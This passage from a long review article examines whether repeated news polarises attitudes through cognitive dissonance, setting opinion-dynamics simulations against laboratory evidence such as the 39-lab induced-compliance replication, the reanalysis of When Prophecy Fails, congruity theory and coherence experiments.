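They then gave each country's network to 2,000 simulated people, using a version of Dalege and colleagues' rules. When these people attended closely to their own consistency and little to other people, Western European populations polarised strongly and Eastern European ones moderately. More attention to other people sharply reduced polarisation in the British simulation but slightly increased it in the Russian one.

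The survey data give both models a realistic look, but only part of each comes from measurement:

| Part of the model | Batzke and colleagues | Burattini Freire and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which beliefs go together | Measured, separately for each group of respondents | Measured, with one network per country |
| Beliefs at the start | Measured | Random |
| Strength of the desire for coherence | Chosen by the researchers | Chosen by the researchers |
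| Changes of belief and final polarisation | Simulated | Simulated |

Burattini Freire and colleagues compared the simulated polarisation with the networks they fed into the simulation, not with how polarised the countries really are. The contrast between East and West therefore follows from the assumptions and has not yet been checked against events.

The measured correlation between opposition to immigration and opposition to the European Union shows only that the same people tend to hold both views. The claim about news depends on a further step, that changing someone's mind about one would change their mind about the other. Some of these people may instead have adopted both views from the same party. Burattini Freire and colleagues also acknowledge that a single network for a whole country is unrealistic.

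### Liking people, disliking groups

*A Weighted Balance Model of Opinion Hyperpolarization* (Schweighofer, Schweitzer and Garcia, 2020) builds on Heider's balance theory to explain hyperpolarisation, in which two camps hold extreme, opposing views on every issue, so that someone's view on abortion predicts their view on gun control. In its simulations, people's feelings about one another can produce this state even when the issues have no logical connection.

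Their theory uses the square root of the product instead of the product itself, so balance need not favour extremes. If two people both support a policy at 0.5, the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.5, so they should like each other at 0.5. This is perfectly balanced, as it would be if all three numbers were 0.9. As under Heider's rule, something other than the wish for balance must move opinions towards the extremes. Schweighofer and colleagues tested some of the theory's propositions against the 2016 American National Election Survey, but the spread of hyperpolarisation is a simulated result.

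The latte simulation in *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics* gives each of 100 people a fixed loyalty to one of two groups. At first nobody has a real opinion about lattes or knows which group anyone else supports. They learn by observing one another, and after each observation they adjust a related belief to fit. Eventually everyone associates lattes with one group, whose members love them, while members of the other group hate them. People also come to like most members of their own group and dislike most members of the other.

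The two groups took opposite sides on lattes only if people learned readily from one another. With weaker social influence, individuals still became extreme about lattes, but each group contained both lovers and haters. A very strong desire for coherence also reduced polarisation, because beliefs became fixed before people had worked out who belonged to which group. The researchers suggest that something similar may have happened to American attitudes to vaccines, which divided strongly by party only after the COVID-19 pandemic. The model fits that history, but they have not tested it against data.

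Across these models, then, strengthening the desire for consistency has no single effect:

| Model | What the researchers strengthened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kovács and colleagues | The penalty for clashes | Consensus, then camps, then a moderate majority |
| Dalege and colleagues | Attention to conflict among one's own beliefs | More extreme individuals |
| Batzke and colleagues | The importance of coherence when adopting a belief | More polarisation |
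| Burattini Freire and colleagues | Attention to conflict among one's own beliefs | More polarisation, especially in Western Europe |
| *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization* | The adjustment of beliefs towards coherence | Camps appear, then weaken at high settings |

### Polarisation without dissonance

A population can also polarise without anyone trying to avoid dissonance. One alternative mechanism is biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence for one's own side as stronger than equally good evidence against it. *Regular access to constantly renewed online content favors radicalization of opinions*, by Deffuant, Keijzer and Banisch, simulates a person who hears equal numbers of arguments for and against a single topic. The person decides once whether to believe each argument, and is more likely to believe those that agree with the balance of the arguments they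 already accept. With a bias of 0.5, someone who has accepted two more arguments for a policy than against it has a 73% chance of believing the next supporting argument and a 27% chance of believing the next opposing one.

A person who starts out neutral will accept slightly more arguments on one side by chance, and the bias then amplifies that lean. After ten rounds of four arguments, average extremity on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.46 when only 12 arguments were available and 0.96 when every argument was new, as it might be online. Because the direction of the lean is random, many such people would form two camps of about equal size. This would happen even with balanced news, no links between different attitudes and no cause for discomfort.

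In *Rational social and political polarization*, Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2019) model agents who favour coherence but feel no discomfort. The agents deliberate as a group, but their limited mental resources prevent them from using everything they hear. Those who cope by favouring what coheres with the rest of their views tend to split into opposed subgroups. Singer and colleagues argue that favouring coherence in this way is rational for a limited mind. If they are right, finding that people keep the reasons that fit together would not show that they felt dissonance.

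The way people respond to those who disagree with them can also be enough to produce polarisation. Schweighofer and colleagues report that in older models with a single issue, agents who only move closer to one another reach consensus, agents who listen only to people like themselves can form several clusters, and agents who move away from people they disagree with (repulsion) can end up at two poles. Kovács and colleagues point out that agents in their model move apart without a repulsion rule, as a side effect of keeping their beliefs coherent. This makes it hard to distinguish dissonance from repulsion by observing only how opinions change.

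Not every kind of bias makes repetition polarising. In *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2014) describe a listener who ignores opinions that have nothing in common with their own. Suppose someone who puts the chance of an event at 60% keeps hearing from a person who puts it at 80%. If the listener gives both views equal weight, the formula takes them to about 65% after one message and closer to 80% with each repetition, but never past it, so they end up agreeing with the source instead of becoming more extreme than the source. The main difference from Zafeiris's model is the lack of reassurance, meaning that a message that exactly matches the listener's opinion has no effect.

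### Why two camps in a simulation prove little

*Opinion dynamics* describes the aim of many such models as "generative sufficiency", which means finding a small set of rules that can produce a pattern such as polarisation. This is a useful test, because the claim about news would be doubtful if coherence-seeking agents never polarised under any settings. But an observation supports one explanation over another only if it is less likely under the other. Dissonance, biased judgement of arguments and repulsion can all lead to two camps, so finding two camps in a real country does little to favour any of them. Modellers also know in advance which pattern they hope to see, and can keep adjusting the rules until it appears.

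*Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that most of these models lack systematic checks against data and rarely offer testable predictions. It would help to calibrate the models, using data to estimate plausible values for their parameters, and then validate them by testing their predictions.

Calibration would matter a great deal for the model of Kovács and colleagues, because d = 2 leads to consensus and d = 4 to two camps. If experiments measured d, which is how much more a clash bothers people than a match pleases them, the measured value would determine which outcome the model predicts, and the researchers could no longer choose a value that polarises the population.

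*Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization* (2024) reports a model whose parameters the researchers chose to match the sizes of information cascades, meaning how far items spread as users pass them on. With those parameters, the simulated opinions also formed two peaks. This is encouraging because the researchers had not tuned the model to produce that result, but many other rules would also have produced two peaks. Calibrating the model on cascade sizes therefore does not validate its account of how opinions form.

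Forecasting is a harder test. In *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026) calibrated four models of social influence on early rounds of the European Social Survey, then gave each model the real answers from one round and had it predict the next. On six questions, including attitudes to immigration in the United Kingdom and satisfaction with democracy in Finland, no model consistently beat a forecast that nothing would change. The best settings were usually those that stopped the simulated people from influencing one another.

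The calibration method had worked on artificial data generated by the models, so faulty calibration alone does not explain the failure. However, none of the four was a model of coherent belief systems, and the procedure disadvantages models with a lot of randomness. It also tests only the overall distribution of opinion, because the survey samples different people each time. The same test could be applied to a coherence model, and until one passes, there is little reason to trust such models to forecast how a population will respond to a year of news.

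Zimmerman, Pedraza and colleagues (2024), in *Attraction by pairwise coherence explains the emergence of ideological sorting*, provide an example of a distinctive prediction, one that rival explanations do not share. Earlier experiments had found that people are drawn to members of their own political side whose views are consistently left-wing or right-wing. When Zimmerman and colleagues left this preference out of their model, agents became opinionated, but consistent and mixed combinations of views were equally common. When they included it, consistent combinations became more common than mixed ones. They then examined 24,035 opinions on 67 topics and found signs of the preference in political topics but not in topics that people do not regard as political. This match between the model and the data is more informative than the emergence of two camps alone would be, because similarity between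 people could not have produced the same result. However, the preference is for consistency in other people, so the result is not evidence of discomfort with one's own inconsistency.

The claim about news could lead to similar predictions. A newspaper might report again that the politician opposes the vaccine, without giving a new argument for or against either. In the model of Deffuant and colleagues, attitudes should not change, because an argument that a person already knows has no further effect. In Zafeiris's model, the report should still shift people's attitudes to the politician and the vaccine together, unless those attitudes are already at an extreme.

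## Laboratory tests of cognitive dissonance

In models that include dissonance, clashing thoughts are unpleasant and people change their attitudes to relieve the feeling. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s, but mostly with clashes between people's opinions and their own behaviour. A news report creates a different kind of clash, because the listener has only learned something, not done anything.

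### Arguing against one's own opinion

The most common method is induced compliance. Researchers get people to do something that contradicts their attitude, then check whether the attitude has changed to match what they did. In an early experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) paid students either a small or a large sum to tell someone that a dull task was enjoyable. The students who received the small sum came to think better of the task. They had less of an excuse than those who received the large sum, who could tell themselves they had done it for the money.

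Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of money. They asked students to write in favour of a policy the students opposed, and either stressed that the students were free to refuse or simply told them to begin. Unlike students who were told to write, those who agreed freely cannot blame the researcher. Since they have already written the essay, changing their attitude is the easiest way to remove the conflict.

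Croyle and Cooper (1983) ran a typical dissonance experiment with 30 students who opposed a ban on alcohol on campus. Ten chose to argue for the ban, ten were told to argue for it, and ten chose to argue against it. Those who chose to argue for the ban changed their attitudes far more than the others. The effect size, d, was 2.40, which means the groups' averages differed by 2.4 times the typical spread of scores within a group. The average effect in social psychology is about 0.43 by one estimate and 0.30 by another. Because each group had only ten people, the result was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.40 to 3.37.

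### The experiment in 39 laboratories

These figures come from *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), for which Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated the experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. In nearly all the laboratories, students rated several university policies at least a week beforehand. When they came in, they learned that a committee was considering one of these policies, usually a rise in tuition fees, and wanted arguments from students. They then had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs.

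Vaidis and colleagues compared three groups. The first argued for the policy after the experimenter had reminded them that they could refuse. The second was told to argue for it. The third could also refuse, but wrote about other topics that a future committee might examine. Vaidis and colleagues chose this neutral essay because Croyle and Cooper's third group had defended its own opinion, which might have strengthened that opinion.

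The researchers excluded students who had guessed the study's purpose or would not be at the same university the next year. They also excluded one laboratory that had lost more than half its participants. These exclusions left 3,822 people.

| Average rating | Argued for the policy by choice | Argued for the policy on instruction | Wrote about other topics by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
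| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since the earlier rating | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Choice had no detectable effect on attitudes. Students who were free to refuse felt freer, but they were no more favourable to the policy afterwards than those who acted on instruction (d = -0.03, 95% confidence interval -0.10 to 0.04). Measuring the change in each student's attitude also showed no detectable effect (d = 0.02). Vaidis and colleagues had planned for enough participants to detect an effect of 0.20, a twelfth of the size of the effect in the original experiment. Results did not differ significantly between laboratories, and excluding students who had ignored the essay instructions made little difference.

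Students who chose to argue for the policy ended up more favourable to it than those who wrote about neutral topics (d = 0.26 for final attitudes and 0.31 for attitude change). On a scale from -1 to +1, ratings rose by 0.25 among those who argued for the policy, from about -0.85 to -0.60, and by 0.12 in the neutral group. About half of the first group's rise was therefore not due to arguing for the policy. It may have happened because ratings so close to the bottom of the scale had little room to fall.

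The other half made an extreme attitude milder, as dissonance does in Zafeiris's model, but dissonance may not have been the cause. People who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find some of them convincing. Varying the amount of choice was meant to separate this self-persuasion from dissonance, because both groups had to think of arguments but only the group with more choice had no excuse for writing them. The two groups' attitudes changed equally, so self-persuasion explains the change just as well as dissonance does.

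Vaidis and colleagues reply that self-persuasion does not require discomfort, but the students who argued for the policy did report some. Those who had a choice felt a little more uncomfortable (d = 0.22) and considerably more conflicted (d = 0.58) than the neutral group. This is good evidence that contradicting oneself is unpleasant.

The experiment by Vaidis and colleagues does not show that the unpleasantness of writing the essay changed anyone's mind. Among students who chose to argue for the policy, those who felt more uncomfortable or conflicted were less favourable to it afterwards. If discomfort had produced the difference between the essay groups, that difference should have shrunk after adjusting for discomfort. Instead it grew from 0.46 points to 0.51, and to 0.63 when the analysis adjusted for feelings of conflict. However, the strongest opponents of the policy may have found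 the essay most unpleasant and also been the hardest to persuade, which could hide a real effect of discomfort. The students also rated their feelings only after giving their attitudes, and the researchers did not design the experiment to study feelings.

### Was the instructed group free enough to feel dissonance?

Students who wrote on instruction rated their freedom to decline at 4.44, not far below the midpoint of the scale. The dissonance researchers Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected in a 2024 commentary that this was too high. If these students felt moderately free, they may have experienced dissonance and changed their attitudes too, which would explain why the two groups did not differ.

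Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), members of the replication team, replied to the critics in *When Replication Fails*. They accept that their instructed group felt freer than those in most earlier studies. But they found nine studies in which the instructed group had felt even freer, and the researchers in all nine had interpreted their results as support for the theory. They also point out that dissonance researchers have never agreed on whether attitude change grows steadily with the feeling of choice or appears only above some threshold. If it grows steadily, a two-point gap in perceived freedom should have made at least some difference to attitudes. The critics' objection is stronger if there is a threshold and it lies below 4.44, but nobody has established where it lies.

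In another critique, *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the data and found that students who argued for the policy moved towards it only if they reported feeling highly free. The theory predicts this pattern, but it is a correlation. Sleegers and colleagues suggest it could instead arise because students with strong opinions felt less free to argue the other side and were also less likely to change their minds. In the neutral group, students who felt freer changed less, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain. The comparison between randomly assigned groups avoids these problems, and it showed no effect.

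In a later article, reposted by QOSHE as *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), the Harmon-Joneses question the choice of this experiment for replication. Croyle and Cooper reported two experiments in 1983, and only one produced the expected change in attitudes. The criticism is reasonable, but it also makes the original evidence look weaker.

The older studies cannot easily settle the matter because they were small. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 induced-compliance studies that used essays, including their own. The others had an average of 17 people per group, and none had more than 70. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43, a study comparing two groups needs 86 people in each. With 17, the chance is less than one in four. Unless the true effect is unusually large, many of these studies should have failed to detect it. Sleegers and colleagues suspect that researchers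 left many such failures unpublished. They claim to have cast serious doubt on dissonance theory's most popular method, but not to have disproved the theory.

Another popular method, free choice, has a statistical flaw. People rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls, supposedly because people are justifying their decision. But ratings are imprecise. Suppose someone gives two records 6 out of 10 but likes one slightly more. They will probably choose that record and rate it higher the second time, even if their attitude has not changed. Researchers can correct for this by having a comparison group rate the records twice before choosing, and counting as an effect of the choice only the movement beyond what that group shows. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture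 on Cognitive Dissonance*, a plan for a study of cultural differences, cites concerns about the free-choice method as a reason to use the essay data from Vaidis and colleagues instead.

### When events contradict a belief

Studies of belief disconfirmation resemble news exposure more closely, since they involve people who learn that something they believe is false. The best known, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is a field study rather than an experiment. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The researchers and their paid observers joined the group by posing as believers.

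No saucer came, and early on the 21st Martin announced a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity now contacted newspapers and tried to win converts. Festinger and his colleagues had expected this. They argued that people who are deeply committed to a belief and have fellow believers around them can respond to disproof by believing more strongly and recruiting others.

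Kelly (2025) reports in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* that the researchers' records contradict much of this account. *When Prophecy Fails* describes only a brief burst of recruiting before the failed prophecy, but Kelly found months of it. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's leading followers, wrote to publishers about the predicted flood. The book states that apparently none printed his first letter, but a magazine did in September 1954. On 19 December, the researchers noted that Martin had so many callers that she was passing them to "lieutenants".

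The researchers also influenced what they were studying. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. After the saucers failed to appear, he pressed members to admit that the prophecy had failed, mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and left the house. Outside, he told Laughead that he was losing his faith, and Laughead responded with a speech about why he himself had to keep believing. Riecken then went back in and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after this. Kelly concludes that Riecken caused both the speech and the message. The timing supports this, though Martin might have found a similar explanation without him.

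The new belief did not last long either. The group soon broke up, and in 1955 Martin told a magazine that she had not really expected saucers to collect her physically. Her followers later published 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy. Several later studies of other religious groups also found that failed predictions reduced recruitment or weakened conviction.

Kelly's evidence is strong against the claim that the group became more active and stayed convinced, but weaker against the idea that people reinterpret events to protect a belief. Kelly accepts that members held on to the revised story for some days and Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in contact with extraterrestrials. Laughead later suggested that perhaps it was their spirits that had been "lifted", which sounds like an explanation invented to save part of the prophecy. A single group with no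 comparison group can't show how common such reinterpretation is, or whether discomfort caused it.

In their QOSHE article, the Harmon-Joneses reply to a *New Yorker* article that had used the cult's break-up to question the theory. They argue that Festinger and his colleagues never predicted that beliefs would always intensify or that the effect would be permanent, and had set out five conditions for the effect in 1956. They also stress that the theory rests on thousands of later experiments. This answers the point about the break-up well, but their article does not address Riecken's interference. If the researchers helped to produce the response they had predicted, their account is poor evidence for the effect even if all five conditions were met.

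The Harmon-Joneses also cite a more controlled study, which the psychologist Daniel Batson published in 1975. Christians read an article indicating that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who believed the article was true later expressed a stronger belief in his divinity. This result is striking because these readers had not simply dismissed the article. But Batson could not randomly assign people to believe it, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how worried they already were about their faith.

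Batson's believers became more extreme in response to the clash itself. Even if this result is sound, it does not support the two-belief model, in which dissonance weakens attitudes. Psychologists call moving away from a message like this backfire. If backfire were common, repeated news could polarise people more directly than Zafeiris describes. But someone who liked both a politician and a vaccine might then end up liking both even more after the politician attacked the vaccine.

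### Discomfort while reading the news

In *Cognitive Dissonance or Credibility?*, Metzger, Hartsell and Flanagin (2015) measured dissonance during exposure to news itself. They showed each of 2,146 American adults a screenshot of a news story about either same-sex marriage or funding for Planned Parenthood, an organisation that provides abortions. The story appeared on a news website that was conservative (such as Fox News), liberal (such as NPR) or balanced (such as CNN).

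The main test of dissonance compared people whose party leaned the same way as the website, people whose party leaned the other way, and people who saw a balanced site. It excluded anyone who misjudged the site's leaning, which left about 690 people. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including "I felt uncomfortable while reading this news story".

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Opposing website | Balanced website | Agreeing website |
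|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | 2.92 | 2.58 | 2.36 |
| Credibility of the website | 2.31 | 3.14 | 3.05 |
| Likelihood of choosing it in future | 1.70 | 2.34 | 2.52 |

Opposing news produced the most dissonance, as the theory predicts. But even for opposing news, the average rating was just below the scale's midpoint, where people neither agree nor disagree. Metzger and colleagues conclude that dissonance does not powerfully influence which news people choose.

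The mechanism could still operate despite the low scores. Readers saw only one story, and mild discomfort could matter if each report moved attitudes slightly and the shifts added up. The average could also be low even if a minority of readers were very uncomfortable. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that dissonance may have been low because the readers had not chosen the website or committed themselves to anything.

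The difference between the groups is not clear support for the mechanism either, because the scale measured dislike of the news as well as discomfort. Three of the nine statements were about agreeing with the story, enjoying it and liking the source, with the scores reversed. Someone who strongly rejected those three and strongly denied any regret, discomfort or doubt would score 2.33, almost the same as the average of 2.36 for readers of agreeing websites. Readers of opposing websites averaged 2.92. If they had scored 1.7 points higher on those three statements and no higher on the other six, that would have produced the whole gap without any extra discomfort.

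Metzger and colleagues also defined a clash differently from the claim about news. They compared a person's party with a website's leaning, rather than showing people a report that set two things they liked against each other. A committed Democrat who dislikes both Fox News and the opinions in its stories may find reading them unpleasant without having any conflict to resolve.

### Avoiding news that clashes

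Festinger thought that the wish to avoid or reduce dissonance would lead people to choose news that agrees with their views over news that does not, a behaviour called selective exposure. Early tests gave mixed results, and Metzger and colleagues note that reviews in 1967 and 1985 found too little evidence for selective exposure. Studies from the internet era have supported it more consistently. In one survey of American news consumers, 64% of Republicans regularly used at least one conservative source, compared with 26% of Democrats. In another, nearly a quarter of people almost exclusively used sources that shared their point of view.

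These surveys also show that many people hear from more than one side. In the experiment by Metzger and colleagues, people were not significantly more likely to return to an agreeing website than to a balanced one, although the balanced one had made them more uncomfortable. If people chose sources mainly to avoid dissonance, they should have preferred the agreeing website. Their choices matched their ratings of credibility more closely than their discomfort, which suggests that people may avoid opposing news because they don't trust it. However, Metzger and colleagues asked people what they would choose, and some may have favoured the balanced website because that answer seemed more respectable.

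If people avoid news reports that conflict with their beliefs, any polarisation among them would have to come from reassurance alone, as it would among people who reject all such reports.

### One's own conduct and other people's news

The claim about news needs dissonance over incoming information. In the vaccine example, the listener has done nothing inconsistent.

Students in an induced-compliance experiment know that they wrote the essay, so they can't resolve its conflict with their attitudes by denying it, but a listener can disbelieve a news report or lose interest in it. Even if Vaidis and colleagues had found a large effect of choice, it would not have shown that listeners change their attitudes instead.

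The failure to find an effect of choice is weaker evidence against the claim about news than against several prominent versions of dissonance theory, which treat free choice, and the responsibility that comes with it, as essential. Under those versions, news about someone else's behaviour should cause little dissonance, because the listener is not responsible for it. More recent versions hold that inconsistency alone is enough to cause dissonance. The claim about news requires one of these, and the results from the 39 laboratories fit them somewhat better, since students reported similar discomfort whether or not they had a choice. But those students had contradicted themselves in writing, which listeners have not.

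News can also conflict with a person's own conduct. The attack on the vaccine creates a conflict more like the students' for someone who has campaigned for the politician for years than for someone who merely likes the politician.

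## Experiments on whether linked attitudes move together

In the closest laboratory equivalent to hearing a politician attack a vaccine, researchers measure people's attitudes to two things before and after giving them a message that connects the two. By the mid-1950s psychologists had a precise theory of how these attitudes should change, and it conflicts with Zafeiris's model.

### Congruity theory

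Osgood and Tannenbaum (1960), in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, explain congruity theory, which they first published in 1955. It applies when a source, such as a politician, praises or attacks an idea. People can like some things and dislike others without strain until a message connects two of them. The theory then predicts how far the attitude to each will move on a scale from -3 (very unfavourable) to +3 (very favourable).

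1. Two attitudes are congruent if they are equally far from neutral, on the same side after praise and on opposite sides after an attack.
2. The pressure on an attitude is the distance from its present position to the position that would make it congruent with the other.
3. The less extreme attitude gives way more. Each attitude's share of the pressure is in inverse proportion to its own distance from neutral.

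Let s be the attitude to the source and o the attitude to the idea, with K = +1 for praise and -1 for an attack. The three rules then give:

new s = s + |o| / (|s| + |o|) × (K × o - s)

new o = o + |s| / (|s| + |o|) × (K × s - o)

Suppose a person rates a politician at +2 and an idea at +1, and the politician endorses the idea. The pressure on the attitude to the politician is 1 - 2 = -1, and the pressure on the attitude to the idea is 2 - 1 = +1. The politician's rating moves by a third of its pressure, so it falls by 0.33. The idea's rating moves by two-thirds of its pressure, so it rises by 0.67. Both end at about +1.67.

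In the two-belief model, both attitudes rise. The table shows that model on the same scale, for the case where people believe the report, ρ is 1 and there is no noise.

| Politician and idea before | Report | Congruity theory | Two-belief model |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and +1 | Politician praises idea | +1.67 and +1.67 | +2.67 and +1.67 |
| +2 and +2 | Politician praises idea | +2 and +2 | +3 and +3 |
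| +2 and 0 | Politician praises idea | +2 and +2 | +2 and 0 |
| +2 and +1 | Politician attacks idea | +1 and -1 | +1.33 and +0.33 |

In the first row, both theories predict the same final attitude to the idea, so an experiment can distinguish them only by also measuring attitudes to the politician. Congruity theory predicts that a well-liked source loses favour by praising something people like less, and can lose favour even by attacking something they dislike. Osgood and Tannenbaum's example is Eisenhower, rated +3, denouncing Egyptian control of the Suez Canal, rated -2. His rating should fall slightly, because people dislike Egyptian control less strongly than they like him.

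In the third row, congruity theory has an advantage over the two-belief model because it allows people to form a first impression of an unfamiliar idea from the person who supports it. But a single endorsement seems unlikely to make them like the idea and the person equally.

The theories' predictions differ most for repeated endorsements. After one endorsement, the two attitudes in the first row are equal, so under congruity theory a second endorsement changes nothing. In the two-belief model, the second endorsement moves both to +3. Congruity theory therefore gives no reason to expect repeated news to make people extreme. Osgood and Tannenbaum thought people drift towards all-or-nothing judgements, but they attributed this to a separate preference for simplicity, which is not in the formula.

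The theory also allows for disbelief, which it assumes grows at an increasing rate as a message becomes more incongruous, until the message has no effect. Few people, for example, would believe a report that Eisenhower sponsored communism.

### Measuring the source and the idea

Aggarwai (1972), in *Intensity of Assertive Copula, Incongruity and Attitude Change*, recounts that Osgood and Tannenbaum's formula originally predicted equal changes in attitudes to the source and the idea when both were equally extreme, but they found that attitudes to the idea changed more. They modified the theory, and later research did not settle which version was better. In an experiment by McEwen, attitudes to the topic of a message came closer to the predictions when the message was as intense as the topic, but attitudes to the source showed no similar pattern. McEwen suspected that this was partly because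 participants liked the supposedly popular source less than the design required.

Cohen (1971), in *Models of Attitude Change in the Passive Communication Paradigm*, ran a more thorough test. Participants read about five invented members of a drama club and watched a short video of each one. Each member then described the other four, for 20 messages in all. Before and after each message, participants rated the speaker and the person being described.

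The results contradicted both congruity theory and balance theory. Participants' attitudes to the person described moved a constant fraction of the way towards the opinion in the message, whether or not they liked the speaker. They came to like the speaker more if the message was kind and less if it was unkind, whether or not they liked the person described.

Cohen's results are as hard to reconcile with Zafeiris's rule as with congruity theory, although the study was not designed to test anything like that rule. In the two-belief model, the change in each attitude depends on the product of the two attitudes, but Cohen found that the changes were independent. Given Cohen's results, a warm message could still raise both attitudes, as the model predicts for an endorsement, but repeating it would move them towards the message's position and never past it.

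The participants had little reason to care about a fictional drama club, and people may connect their attitudes more closely when judging a politician they have voted for. Random error in the ratings, to which Cohen devoted a chapter, can also be mistaken for the loss of favour that congruity theory predicts. Even so, none of these experiments supports the two-belief model's distinctive prediction that a source and an idea people already like will each become more popular because they fit together.

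### Arguments that fall into line with a verdict

Evidence that people make their judgements fit together is stronger when they have a decision to reach. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) asked students to judge a fictional libel case. An investor, Smith, posted a negative message online about a software company, Quest. Quest's share price collapsed, and the company went bankrupt and sued him. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message was true, what Smith's motive was, and whether the internet was more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not.

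Before hearing of the case, the students rated similar claims in unrelated settings. Their answers on one point did little to predict their answers on another. After reading the case, 26 students decided for Quest and 22 for Smith, and three-quarters were highly confident in their verdict. They also now tended to agree with their chosen side on every point. Average agreement with Quest, on a scale from -5 to +5, rose from 0.37 to 1.42 among Quest's supporters and fell from -0.20 to -1.56 among Smith's.

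Some students rated the arguments before giving a verdict, while they waited for another judge's ruling. Most of the shift had already happened by then, which counts against Festinger's view that people bring their thoughts into line only after a decision, to justify it. However, these students had already said which side they were leaning towards, and some may have privately made up their minds.

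The experiment resembles the last step of the claim about news, because people who read the same ambiguous material reached opposite conclusions, even without repeated exposure. But the students had to choose a winner, whereas someone who reads news about a politician and a vaccine doesn't have to reach a verdict on either.

Holyoak and Simon's third experiment tested whether changing one judgement changes the others. Half of the 64 students read that Smith had a history of honest concern for the companies he invested in, and the other half read that he had a history of unscrupulous manipulation. This difference directly concerned only his motive, but it also affected the verdict. Of the students who read about the bad Smith, 78% decided for Quest, compared with 28% of those who read about the good Smith. They were also more likely to think that his message was false, that it had caused the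 collapse, and that he had broken a company regulation.

Only the judgements about Smith's own conduct and its consequences clearly moved, and it is reasonable to suspect that a known manipulator has posted something false. The judgements with the least logical connection to Smith's character, about free speech and whether the internet resembled a newspaper, moved in the expected direction, but neither difference was statistically significant. Simon (2004) later described the results more strongly, as a shift in all the other judgements, including some with no connection to the one the researchers had changed. Holyoak and Simon found that a statistical model in which the effect spread through the verdict fitted better than models based on Smith's credibility, but 64 people is a small sample for such a comparison.

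The students also misremembered their earlier opinions. When Holyoak and Simon asked them about half an hour later to repeat their original ratings, both groups recalled ratings closer to their current position than the ones they had given. This is a problem for any survey that asks people whether the news has changed their minds, because someone who has come to dislike a politician may sincerely report never having liked them much.

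Simon and Holyoak (2002), in *Structural Dynamics of Cognition*, place these findings in a tradition that runs from balance and congruity theory to computer models of many connected beliefs. In such a model, every argument strengthens the verdict it supports and weakens the rival verdict, and each verdict strengthens the arguments for it. The program repeats these adjustments until the network stops changing. In Holyoak and Simon's simulation, a slightly stronger dislike of regulating the internet was enough to shift the whole network towards Smith.

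### Students during the Gulf War

Laboratory experiments lack the intense news coverage of a war. Holyoak, Spellman and Ullman (1993), in *A Coherence Model of Cognitive Consistency*, surveyed 129 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, during the first two days of the Gulf War in 1991 and again two weeks later. Students' support for American military action correlated with their views on pacifism, isolationism, the legitimacy of the intervention and the Iraqi president, Saddam Hussein.

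When a student's support for the war changed, the other four attitudes tended to change in a consistent direction. The change in attitudes to pacifism is the most interesting, because two weeks of events in the Gulf gave students no obvious reason to change their minds about whether violence is wrong in principle. A student who came to support the war may have become less of a pacifist to keep the two attitudes consistent.

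The same data fit other explanations. A student who became less of a pacifist for some other reason might then have supported the war, or conversations with friends might have changed both attitudes at once. Every student lived through the same war, so there was no comparison group unexposed to the news. Linked attitudes can also move together towards moderation, so the correlated changes are evidence for consistency, not polarisation.

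In *The Impact of the Gulf War on the Ingredients of Presidential Evaluations*, Krosnick and Brannon used national survey data from the same period and found that constant coverage of the Gulf War changed which beliefs Americans drew on when they judged President George Bush's performance. This fits the idea that news can link things people had previously considered separately, which is different from changing what they think of each one.

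### Why correlation is not enough

In 1964 Philip Converse, who studied how voters organise their opinions, distinguished two ways in which a person's attitudes can be linked. Attitudes show static constraint if knowing one helps to predict another, and dynamic constraint if changing one leads the person to change the other. The claim about how news polarises beliefs concerns dynamic constraint, but most surveys measure only static constraint.

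Two attitudes can move together even if they are almost uncorrelated across a population. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, give an example of this in which a message raises everyone's first attitude by one point, and this raises everyone's second attitude by one point. The correlation between the two attitudes stays the same. Attitudes can also be strongly correlated without one moving the other, for example when people took both from the same party.

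Social pressure can also produce a correlation. *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (2023) reports a question-order experiment in which people gave more ideologically consistent answers if the survey had first reminded them of ideological norms. Research by Mark Brandt, which Grossmann summarises in *How we connect our political beliefs*, suggests that views that tend to go together in society, such as support for abortion rights and opposition to the death penalty among Americans, may not be connected in a person's own mind.

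### Changing one attitude and watching the others

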